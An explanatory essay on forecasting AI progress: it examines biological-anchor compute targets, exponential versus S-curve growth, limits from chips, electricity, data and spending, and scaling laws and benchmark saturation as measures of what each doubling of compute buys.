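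Using the brain's speed as the target has a more serious problem. Carlsmith pointed out that in 2020 a $10,000 graphics processor could perform about 10^14 operations per second, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku about 4 × 10^17. Computers had therefore already covered the range he found most plausible, but nobody had built human-level AI. The missing part was software, which researchers now produce by training neural networks. Training a network takes far more computing than using it. One image classifier needed about 10^10 operations to label a picture and about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

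### Targets for training

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, moved the target from running a human-level system to training one. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computing it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train a "transformative" model. By this she meant one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which isn't quite the same as human-level AI. For her main estimates she used the formula

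training compute = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the number of operations the model performs in the time a person would take to process the same material. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. K × P^α is the number of examples the model needs, where K and the exponent α come from experiments on existing models. H is the "horizon", the amount of experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better. The horizon is about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but might be years for one that learns to run a company.

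Cotra set F at about 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and P at about 3 × 10^14. Her biggest source of uncertainty was the horizon. She considered anything from one second to a billion seconds (32 years) possible, which alone spans 30 doublings. She split this range into three hypotheses and added three others. The table combines the medians in Epoch AI's summary with Cotra's own probabilities. It uses the formula for the share of doublings, with AlexNet as the first square and PaLM as the present.

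| Basis of the estimate | Median operations | Cotra's probability | Doublings from AlexNet | Share done by 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 34 | 65% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% | 48 | 47% |
| Network with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% | 51 | 44% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 56 | 40% |
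| Neural network, horizon up to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% | 64 | 35% |
| All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 77 | 29% |

Cotra gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that every one of these figures is too low. So in 2022 someone could have called AI two-thirds of the way there or less than a third, without disputing any fact about the computers. (The long-horizon estimate comes out at 64 doublings, which is a coincidence.)

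Cotra's own forecast doesn't use the first square. The date of arrival depends only on how many doublings remain and how fast they come, so she projected spending, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms to estimate when a developer could afford each target. Epoch AI reported that this gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and a 47% chance before 2050. Calculating the halfway point requires knowing how many doublings remain, and a forecaster who knows that number doesn't need the halfway point.

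*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, revisited the forecast using a 2025 review by John Crox. The review compared Cotra's assumptions, and those of a later model by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's measurements. Both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computing. They badly underestimated progress in algorithms, expecting efficiency to rise 30% a year when it actually tripled each year. Effective compute, which combines hardware with better algorithms, therefore grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

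Cotra had relied mainly on a study that found the computing needed to match AlexNet's performance had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because nobody could optimise for that directly. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component. Later research found that efficiency improves much more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious gains, than on hard ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy task by then.

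Alexander argued that the choice of anchors mattered much less than this error, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. His argument holds up to a point. He put the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude, or 40 doublings. Closing it takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and under 12 at 10.7-fold. A hundredfold mistake in the target shifts the date by less than four years at the slower rate and about two at the faster. But Cotra's six targets span 43 doublings, more than the whole gap, so the forecast is robust only if the truth lies near the middle of her range. Alexander thought it was still hard to tell whether that average came from a sound method or luck.

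Other critics had predicted some of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distrusted the anchors altogether and expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. The blogger Nostalgebraist warned that the elaborate model depended mainly on one or two numbers, and that Cotra had barely researched one of them, algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the forecast was overconfident because it treated growth rates as fixed values.

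When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030 for human-level AI. Alexander noted that this matches current expectations, which is a good sign for the method but weak evidence that the target, the last square, is right. The reviewers could check how fast computing had grown because that had already happened, but nobody can check the target until someone reaches it.

### One per cent of the genome

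Kurzweil's favourite example of a halfway point, the Human Genome Project, avoids this difficulty because everyone knew where the end was. The project began in 1990 with a 15-year plan to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. According to Kurzweil, scientists had about a ten-thousandth of the sequence in 1989. Seven and a half years into the project they had 1%, and sceptics said it was bound to fail. But 1% needs only seven more doublings to pass 100%, and Kurzweil says "that is exactly what happened".

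On these figures, the project was halfway at 1% when measured in doublings. It takes 6.6 doublings to go from a ten-thousandth to a hundredth, and another 6.6 to go from a hundredth to the whole. A straight-line forecast from 1% in seven and a half years would have given a total of 750 years. Kurzweil was right that this was the wrong way to extrapolate. His average rate of one doubling a year also fits, since 13.3 doublings starting in 1990 would end in about 2003, when the project finished.

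Its output along the way was much less regular.

| Date | Position of the project |
|---|---|
| September 1994 | Genetic map complete |
| October 1998 | Physical map complete; about 6% of the sequence finished |
| Spring 1999 | About 10% covered, at least in draft |
| June 2000 | First draft announced, covering about 90% |
| November 2002 | Capacity above 1.4 billion finished bases a year |
| April 2003 | 99% of the gene-containing regions finished |

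If the sequenced share had doubled steadily each year from a ten-thousandth in 1990, it would have reached 2.6% by October 1998, when the project had more than twice that, and about 8% by mid-2000, when the draft covered 90%. Coverage rose from about 10% to more than 90% in roughly fifteen months, a doubling time of less than five months. The project then needed almost three more years to turn the draft into finished sequence. NHGRI, the US institute that led the American effort, defined finished sequence as having fewer than one error per 10,000 letters and no gaps that the technology of the time could close. Whether the project was nearly done in 2000 or still had most of its work left therefore depended on whether draft sequence counted.

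The figure of 1% also understated what the scientists had done. Much of the early effort went into maps, which show where a piece of DNA belongs, and the percentage of bases sequenced doesn't measure that work. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Results* shows that both the genetic map and the physical map exceeded their targets. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Human Genome Project Information Archive* says the planners revised their first five-year plan in 1993 because progress had been unexpectedly fast. By October 1998 they had brought the finishing date forward to 2003, according to the official timeline's entry for *1998*. The sceptics spoke before the physical map was finished and the new date was set, but even without a theory of exponential growth, they could already have known about the genetic map and the 1993 revision.

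The growth came from decisions and money as much as from any law of growth. The sequencing centres ended their pilot projects and moved to mass production with new machines, and in May 1998 a private company, soon named Celera, announced that it would sequence the genome first. By the end, capacity was high enough for the last doubling to take about a year. In 1997, a careful observer could have found good reasons to expect faster sequencing by looking at the project's budgets and equipment, but not by looking at the 1% figure alone.

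The inference was sound, or nearly so, for four reasons. The genome has a measured size. Progress is counted from a true zero, when no bases have been read, so 2% is twice 1%. The centres could keep increasing their output for the few years required (whether computing can keep doubling is a separate and harder question). Finally, the work was cumulative, so a base read in 1996 still counted toward the total in 2003.

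Even here, the last condition held only approximately. The finished sequence of 2003 left out about 8% of the genome, mostly long repetitive stretches that scientists couldn't piece together with the machines of the time. Another group of scientists published those stretches in 2022, so going from 92% to 100%, about an eighth of a doubling, took nineteen years.

Kurzweil then applied the example to technology as a whole. According to O'Keefe's *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (2007), he believed that humanity was near the same 1% moment in technological growth and that computers would surpass human intelligence by 2027. But nobody has measured the total of which this is 1%. The 2027 date doesn't follow from the example either. If technology doubles every year, as Kurzweil said information technologies do, 1% in 2007 becomes 100% in 2014. If it doubles every decade, his usual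 estimate for the overall rate of progress, it reaches 100% around 2073. AI experts' estimates of how much of the way to human-level AI the field has come also depend on an unmeasured total.

Measures of ability also often lack a true zero. In chess, for example, only the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. A program rated 1,400 seems to be one doubling away from a champion rated 2,800. If everyone's rating rose by 1,000 points, every prediction would stay the same, but the program would have 2,400 points to the champion's 3,800 and would seem to be only two-thirds of a doubling away.

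## Whether the doubling can continue

Even a correct estimate of the last square is no help if computing stops doubling on the way there. Many things that grow exponentially at first later slow down and level off, which gives an S-curve on a graph. The standard example is the logistic curve,

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate at the start, and t₀ is the time when x reaches half the ceiling. Growth is slow at first because there is little to grow from, and slow at the end because there is little room left. Biologists use the curve for rabbits in a fenced field, and forecasters use it for sales of new products.

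### The hidden ceiling

Long before t₀, the exponential term in the formula is much larger than 1, so x(t) is very nearly K e^(−rt₀) × e^(rt), which is ordinary exponential growth. The ceiling K and the midpoint t₀ appear only in the product K e^(−rt₀), so a curve with a higher ceiling and a later midpoint can have almost the same early values. In the table, all three quantities start at 1 and at first double every year.

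| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.99 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 16 |
| 6 | 60.2 | 64.0 | 64 |
| 8 | 204 | 256 | 256 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 970 | 31,728 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 999 | 511,856 | 1,048,576 |

After four years the two curves with ceilings differ by 1.5%, which is less than the error in most estimates of computing power. After eight years the gap is 20%, but by then the lower curve has little more than two doublings left.

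Frase objected to Drum and Yglesias that someone on the steep part of a curve can't tell whether it will level off, and he thought that progress in microprocessors probably would. He took the argument from the novelist Charles Stross, whose example in *Shaping the future* (2007) was travel. The top speed at which people could travel barely changed for most of history. It then shot up, fastest between 1920 and 1950, and by 1980 a few passengers were flying at just over twice the speed of sound. But most airliners have got no faster since the Comet and the Boeing 707 of the 1950s. Forecasters in 1950 extended the curve and expected flying cars and voyages to other planets, and few expected the big changes to come from computers.

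The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI, uses the same example. It describes four scenarios for 2030, all of which it calls plausible, and gives each a historical parallel: aircraft speed for a stall, antibiotic discovery for a slowdown, Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) for steady progress, and DNA sequencing for acceleration. The parallels show that each outcome is possible, but nobody can choose between them without knowing which pattern AI is following.

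Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, tried to estimate from the shape of the logistic curve how much growth remains. An exponential that matches the curve's early growth later exceeds it by p/(1 − p), where p is the share of the ceiling already reached. At 13% of the ceiling the gap is 15%, and Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, took this as the point where nobody could still confuse the two. A trend that still looks exponential therefore has at least a sevenfold rise ahead of it. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, also argued for an upper limit, on the grounds that a process below 10% of its final size can't yet affect society much, just as a seedling a tenth of the height of a tree can still be eaten by rabbits. So a trend that already matters and still looks exponential should grow only seven to ten times more.

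The sevenfold minimum follows from the logistic formula, but the tenfold maximum is wrong. Computers were already handling payrolls and airline bookings in 1971, when Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors. By 2024, Nvidia's largest single chips had 104 billion, about 45 million times as many. In 2012 Modis, using Intel data, expected transistors per processor to increase at most another eightfold and reach a ceiling in the late 2020s. Nvidia's largest chip had 7 billion transistors in 2012, so the company's maximum grew nearly fifteenfold by 2024. Modis was right that growth would slow, since doubling every two years would have produced a 64-fold increase.

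Modis's examples show how hard it is to estimate a ceiling from early data. An exponential curve fits cumulative US oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic curve. When he fitted a logistic curve to world population since the time of Christ, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, more than a hundred times the ceiling he got using only the years 1900 to 2009.

### One S-curve after another

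Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns allows for this, because new methods replace exhausted ones. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that Moore's law would end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide. But he expected computing as a whole to keep growing, because it had already gone through five technologies, each with its own S-curve: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he explained that the pressure to find a new technology increases as the limits of the old one become apparent. For example, engineers turned to transistors when they could no longer shrink vacuum tubes without losing the vacuum.

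He also answered the objection that doubling must stop, as it does when a rabbit population runs out of food and space. He thought technology depends mainly on human ingenuity and the tools it has already produced, and that neither would run short this century.

A series of S-curves adds up to steady exponential growth only under certain conditions. If each new technology raises the ceiling by a factor of c and arrives T years after the last one, performance grows by an average factor of c^(1/T) a year over the long run. A hundredfold improvement every ten years gives a doubling time of 18 months, but the same improvement every twenty years gives a doubling time of three years. Kurzweil's argument therefore requires large improvements that arrive on time, and the evidence from computing up to 2001 consists of only four changeovers.

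Modis doubted that successors would arrive on time. He argued that such sequences alternate between fast and slow periods of similar length, and that the whole sequence follows a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. A successor can also fail commercially. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it was too expensive to run, and no supersonic airliner replaced it.

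In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues showed that when transistors shrink, the power a chip uses per unit of area stays the same. Manufacturers could therefore keep raising clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, without overheating the chip. This stopped working around 2005, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). Intel's clock speeds rose from 740,000 cycles a second in 1971 to 3.8 billion in 2004, more than twelve doublings, but didn't double again in the next twenty years.

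Chipmakers responded by putting several processors on each chip, and AI researchers moved to graphics processors, which perform thousands of simple operations at the same time. Manufacturers had developed graphics processors for video games, so Kurzweil's idea of pressure from an approaching limit explains only part of the change. They suited neural networks because training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is easy to divide into parallel operations. AlexNet's creators trained it on two gaming cards.

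Parallel chips helped much less with work that has to happen in sequence. If a fraction s of a program can't run in parallel, adding processors can make the program at most 1/s times faster, so a program that is 5% sequential can speed up at most twentyfold. After 2005, a new S-curve therefore took over for neural networks, but only partly for many other programs.

Even for neural networks, growth along the new curve has been slower than Kurzweil expected. Going by the 2015 and 2025 prices used earlier to check his forecasts, computing per dollar doubled only about every five years at standard precision. If the 2025 chip uses four-bit numbers, the doubling time is about 20 months, close to the old rate. But that faster rate comes partly from reducing each number from 32 bits to four, and engineers can halve the number of bits only twice more before reaching one.

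### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in MIT Technology Review that software would hold AI back even if hardware kept improving. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their reasoning. They argued that to get the software for human-level AI, people would have to understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought understanding it by 2045 would require science to speed up enormously.

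Allen and Greaves expected science to slow down instead. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) applied the idea to AI, arguing that even exponential improvement may not be enough if the remaining problems get harder faster than the systems get better. Walsh still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but not runaway growth.

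Kurzweil replied in the same magazine within days. He argued that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves assumed, because its design has to fit in the genome. By his estimate, the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and only about half of that concerns the brain, which makes the design smaller than many computer programs. The brain repeats the same structures many times and acquires much of its detail by learning.

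This limits how much information the design contains, but says little about how hard it is to understand. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and although biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, they still can't fully predict what the worm will do. Allen and Greaves have been right so far about the pace of brain science. But AI developers built neural networks from scratch and trained them on data, so Kurzweil's point about learning has held up better than his plan to copy the brain. (Whether research on AI itself is getting harder is a separate question, which depends partly on how much of the work AI can do.)

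### Chips, electricity and data

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year, doubling every five months. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line through twelve leading models since 2012 and finds slower growth of about 3.5-fold a year.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers fivefold annual growth technically feasible until around 2030. It puts the total increase by then at 125-fold in one place and about 3,000-fold in another, which correspond to three and five years of growth at that rate. The table shows the nearest limit on each main input. The dates for electricity, data and money assume that current growth rates continue.

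| Input | Recent growth per year | Nearest limit | When it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for AI chips | 2.7-fold, in spending | Factory capacity | Now, until at least the end of 2027 |
| Electricity for the largest training run | About twofold | About 10 gigawatts | 2029 to 2031 |
| Training data | 2.5-fold | Public text, then images and video | Text about now; the rest 2030 to 2034 |
| Cost of the largest training run | 2.4-fold to 3.5-fold | What investors will pay | Unknown, but before the mid-2030s |

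An AI chip needs advanced logic circuits, very fast memory, and packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, the packaging shortage eased during the year as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded, and memory became the bottleneck. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026) reports that the four companies' spending on memory rose from about $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a forecast that the memory shortage will last until at least the end of 2027.

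AI companies can keep growing for a while by outbidding other buyers, but only until they are buying nearly all the advanced logic produced. If AI's use of advanced logic doubled every year and no factory expanded, its share of production would rise from 12% to 100% in about three years. Starting from 90%, it would take about two months. After that, AI's use could grow only as fast as new factories open, and a chip factory usually takes three to five years to build. *Measured from the feed* (2026) adds that logic may become scarcer too, because AI will use a larger share of it as AI chips move to a newer manufacturing process.

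A company can still grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that a single AI company may own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. Partly for this reason, it concludes that chip production probably won't stop the largest training runs from growing at their current rate before 2030, if investment continues.

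Electricity use by the largest training runs has roughly doubled every year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that these runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030, and that US power companies will be able to supply runs of about 10 gigawatts. If demand keeps doubling each year, it will reach 10 gigawatts between 2029 and 2031. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that a single site of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support a run of between 10^28 and 3 × 10^29 operations. The largest runs of 2026 use about 3 × 10^26, which leaves room for five to ten more doublings of training compute, or two to four years at the current rate. Developers could go further by linking several sites.

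Beyond 2030, growth in training compute depends more on efficiency. Total computing equals the energy used multiplied by the operations per unit of energy. Even at the slower rate of 3.5-fold a year, training compute would grow about 80,000-fold between 2026 and 2035. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* considers a 100-fold to 1,000-fold increase in energy plausible over that period, so efficiency would have to improve by a factor of 80 to 800. According to Walsh, computers had doubled their operations per unit of energy every 19 months since the 1950s. That pace gives a factor of only about 50 in nine years. Unless efficiency improves faster than it has historically, training compute can't keep growing at even the slower rate until 2035.

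Data is the hardest limit to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the public internet contains about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of high-quality text, and that developers already train models on nearly that much. Adding images, audio and video raises the total to between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens, according to the Epoch AI estimate in *AI Sovereignty*. Datasets that start at 10 trillion tokens and grow 2.5-fold a year would reach 400 trillion in about four years and 20 quadrillion in about eight.

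These totals are less informative than they look, because a frame of video conveys less meaning than a paragraph of text, and developers don't yet know how much models can learn from video. Developers can also use models to generate training data. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In subjects where answers are hard to check, errors may accumulate as each model learns from the last one's output.

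### Cheaper computing and higher spending

Training compute grows because a dollar buys more computing and because developers spend more dollars. The two growth factors multiply:

growth in training compute = growth in price-performance × growth in spending.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's figures, reports that the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If compute grows fivefold a year, cheaper computing accounts for a factor of only 1.4 to 2.1. Measured in doublings, between 54% and 78% of the growth has come from higher spending. (The split is rough because the rates cover different periods.)

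Spending on training runs can't outgrow the economy for long, whereas price-performance can improve for decades without taking a larger share of income, as it has since the Second World War. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs cost about $500 million and projects that the next generation will cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. The world economy produces about $120 trillion a year and grows by roughly 3%. At the growth rates above, the cost of a single training run would reach 1% of today's world output between 2032 and 2035, and 100% between 2036 and 2040.

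Developers will probably run short of money before then, because they must pay for whole data centres, while the cost of a training run includes only the part of the equipment's life that the run uses. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion, so ten gigawatts would cost about $400 billion. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that the five largest technology companies together spent slightly more than that on data centres in 2025.

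Spending is still rising fast. Meta announced plans to invest about $65 billion in 2025, and *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites company guidance of $125 billion to $145 billion for 2026. Two more doublings would bring Meta's annual investment to more than $500 billion, over twice its 2025 revenue. Investors may accept this if they expect AI to earn enough, and an AI boom that greatly enlarged the economy would also raise the limit on spending. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may cut investment sharply if the revenue doesn't appear, and treats this possibility as a major reason AI's progress is hard to predict.

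If spending levelled off, training compute would still grow by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1 a year. Its doubling time would lengthen from about five months to between eleven months and two years, a range that includes the 18 months that Kurzweil and Drum assumed. Twenty doublings, which take about nine years at the current rate, would take between 19 and 39 years. Better algorithms would continue to increase effective compute, though perhaps more slowly, because researchers need compute to test them.

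## What each doubling of computing power buys

Even if training compute keeps doubling, the chessboard argument still depends on its last premise, that a model's abilities grow with compute. Researchers have measured precisely how compute affects how well a model predicts text, but that isn't the same as what the model can do. Much of the disagreement about diminishing returns comes from this difference.

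### How fast the error falls

A language model takes a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the right token gets probability p, the model's loss on it is −ln p, and researchers average this loss over a large body of text. An average loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in seven.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as the models, the data and the compute grew. (Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, was one of the authors.) With C for training compute and C₀ for a constant, the curve is

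L = (C₀/C)^0.05.

Doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, because it multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966. Doubling only the parameters or only the data also lowers the loss by just a few per cent, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as diminishing returns. To halve the loss, compute must grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million. Those 20 doublings take ten years if compute doubles every six months, and thirty years if it doubles every 18 months, as Kurzweil has it.

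Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve had to flatten somewhere before zero. Two years later, a group at Google's DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best way to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted their results with a formula that has a floor built in:

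L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

- E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model can't always know the next word.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from training on only D tokens.

The last two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that better training could remove. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher and more than four times the data. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher with the same amount of compute.

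The constants in the original formula were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the curve, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early.

For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D), the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974. The first term, 92% of the total, is irreducible. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. If a developer divides them optimally between model size and data, the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −ab/(a + b), which is −0.178. Each doubling of compute then removes about 12% of the remaining reducible loss.

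| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 10 | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 1.848 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.013 | 1.831 |

Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, or 88 times with the original constants. That is five or six doublings. The older formula gives 20 because that is the number needed to halve the whole loss.

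Measured by loss, each doubling of compute improves a model less than the one before. It removes a fixed share of the loss that can still be removed, and that amount keeps shrinking. The grains on the chessboard follow the opposite pattern, with half of them on the last square. If ability were simply low loss, the chessboard argument would therefore fail.

The formula is less reliable far from the data it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that it describes Hoffmann's full dataset well, but that its errors grow with the gap in compute when researchers fit it to small training runs and use it to predict large ones. The floor, E, is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of Chinchilla's entire reducible loss. And the constants describe the methods of 2022, while the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen much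 faster since early 2026 than before.

### Ord's paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord made the most careful case that these are poor returns. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, which turns Kaplan's formula into

compute = k × accuracy^20,

where k is a constant. The data needed grows as the 11th power of accuracy and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if its cost grows faster than the cube of its size. Ord also pointed out that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the one before, and that in most fields people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said that AI companies had halved the error once for a millionfold increase in compute, and that if they wanted to halve it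 twice more, "probably it's game over".

Ord's arithmetic is right for the total loss, but the total is a poor guide to how much more ability models can gain. By the corrected formula, the unpredictability of text accounts for more than half of Chinchilla's loss, so no amount of compute could halve it. This unpredictability sets a floor on the loss, which makes Hoffmann's curve bend away from a straight line. Ord took the bend as evidence of even worse scaling, but a model that reached the floor would predict text as well as anything could.

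A small change in average loss can also accompany a large change in what a model can do. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and a better model gives the right answer a probability of 90% instead of 1%. The average loss falls by ln(90)/1,000, or 0.0045, which is about 0.2% of Chinchilla's loss.

Ord wrote that AI progress was impressive over time but not per unit of resources, and he didn't conclude that scaling had failed. He also explained why people like Amodei were excited about scaling despite its expense. In 2020 the largest training runs cost so little that companies could multiply the budget thousands of times before running out of money, and the possible benefits were enormous. Ord's argument is mostly about cost. It shows that developers will have to pay for each doubling, but it leaves open whether human-level AI is ten doublings away or fifty.

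### Tests that run out of questions

Two papers from the end of 2025 looked for diminishing returns in test scores instead of loss. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and treated a score of 90% as a stand-in for human-level AI. Shukla drew an S-curve through the scores of two models, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Anthropic's Claude 4.1, which levels off near 95%. At the top of the curve, ten times the compute adds only one or two percentage points.

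There is little evidence for this curve. It is drawn through two points, as many other curves could be, and Anthropic has never published the training compute of Claude 4.1. Shukla put Llama's training compute at 10^24 operations, but Meta trained that model on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10^24. Shukla also used 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in Hoffmann's formula 0.34 is the exponent for the number of parameters, and the exponent for compute is about half as large.

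*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) compares yearly gains on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, with spending on AI research and development. Annual spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The spending figures come from firms that track investment in AI companies, so they include a lot of money that never went into training better models.

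The larger problem is measuring progress in points on MMLU, because eliminating the same share of errors adds fewer points as scores rise. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and Gopher raised the record to 60% in 2021, a 16.1-point gain that eliminated 29% of the remaining errors. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.7% in 2024, and a gain of only 3.6 points from there eliminates 32% of the errors. Measured by the share of errors eliminated, progress in 2025 was as fast as in 2021. It cost more, so El Louadi is right that returns per dollar fell, but they fell by much less than the graph suggests.

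On any test with a maximum score, gains eventually shrink, even if the error rate keeps falling at a steady pace. If the share of wrong answers halves every year from 40%, the score goes from 60% to 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%, and the yearly gain shrinks from 20 points to 2.5. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a score never falls as compute grows and can't exceed some limit, the gap in scores between a developer whose compute grows quickly and one whose compute grows slowly must eventually shrink to nothing. The proof needs no assumption about ability. Faulty questions make scores flatten sooner, and researchers who rechecked MMLU in 2024 estimated that about 6% of its questions contained errors.

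Models kept improving on harder tests after the end of 2025. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, on which GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The index can't show how much of this gain came from compute.

An older forecast from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, shows that compute alone can be misleading even below the ceiling. It projected how often AI-written programs would pass their tests as training budgets grew. The pass rate was about 65% for $10 million and 75% for $100 million, and was projected to reach 80% for $1 billion and 90% for $1 trillion. By the time CSET published these numbers, the record pass rate had already exceeded them because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

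### Small gains on long tasks

Supporters of scaling reply that small gains in accuracy compound. Under the task-length formula H = ln(s)/ln(p), raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the length of task a model can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would appear as a gain of only 0.9 percentage points.

Sinha and colleagues found differences of this kind between leading models in 2025. In another version of their adding-up task, each model had to total a whole list in a single reply, and they looked for the longest list it could total correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The formula implies that GPT-5 got about 99.99% of steps right and Gemini 99.81%, a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point, yet GPT-5 could handle a list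 18 times as long.

The formula doesn't account for one mistake leading to another. To measure that effect, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was on its hundredth turn. Very large models stayed almost perfectly accurate when the record had no errors, but errors in the record still made them less accurate. The task was much simpler than real work because it supplied the plan and all the facts. An agent that books flights or fixes software has to work those out, but it can often detect and correct its mistakes.

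Even so, something close to the formula seems to fit real work. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord describes his finding that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person can explain why AI agents fail more often on longer tasks.

Compounding errors also limit the length of tasks that models can complete reliably. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a 693-step task, but for a 99% chance, the task can be only about ten steps long. The second limit matters more to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

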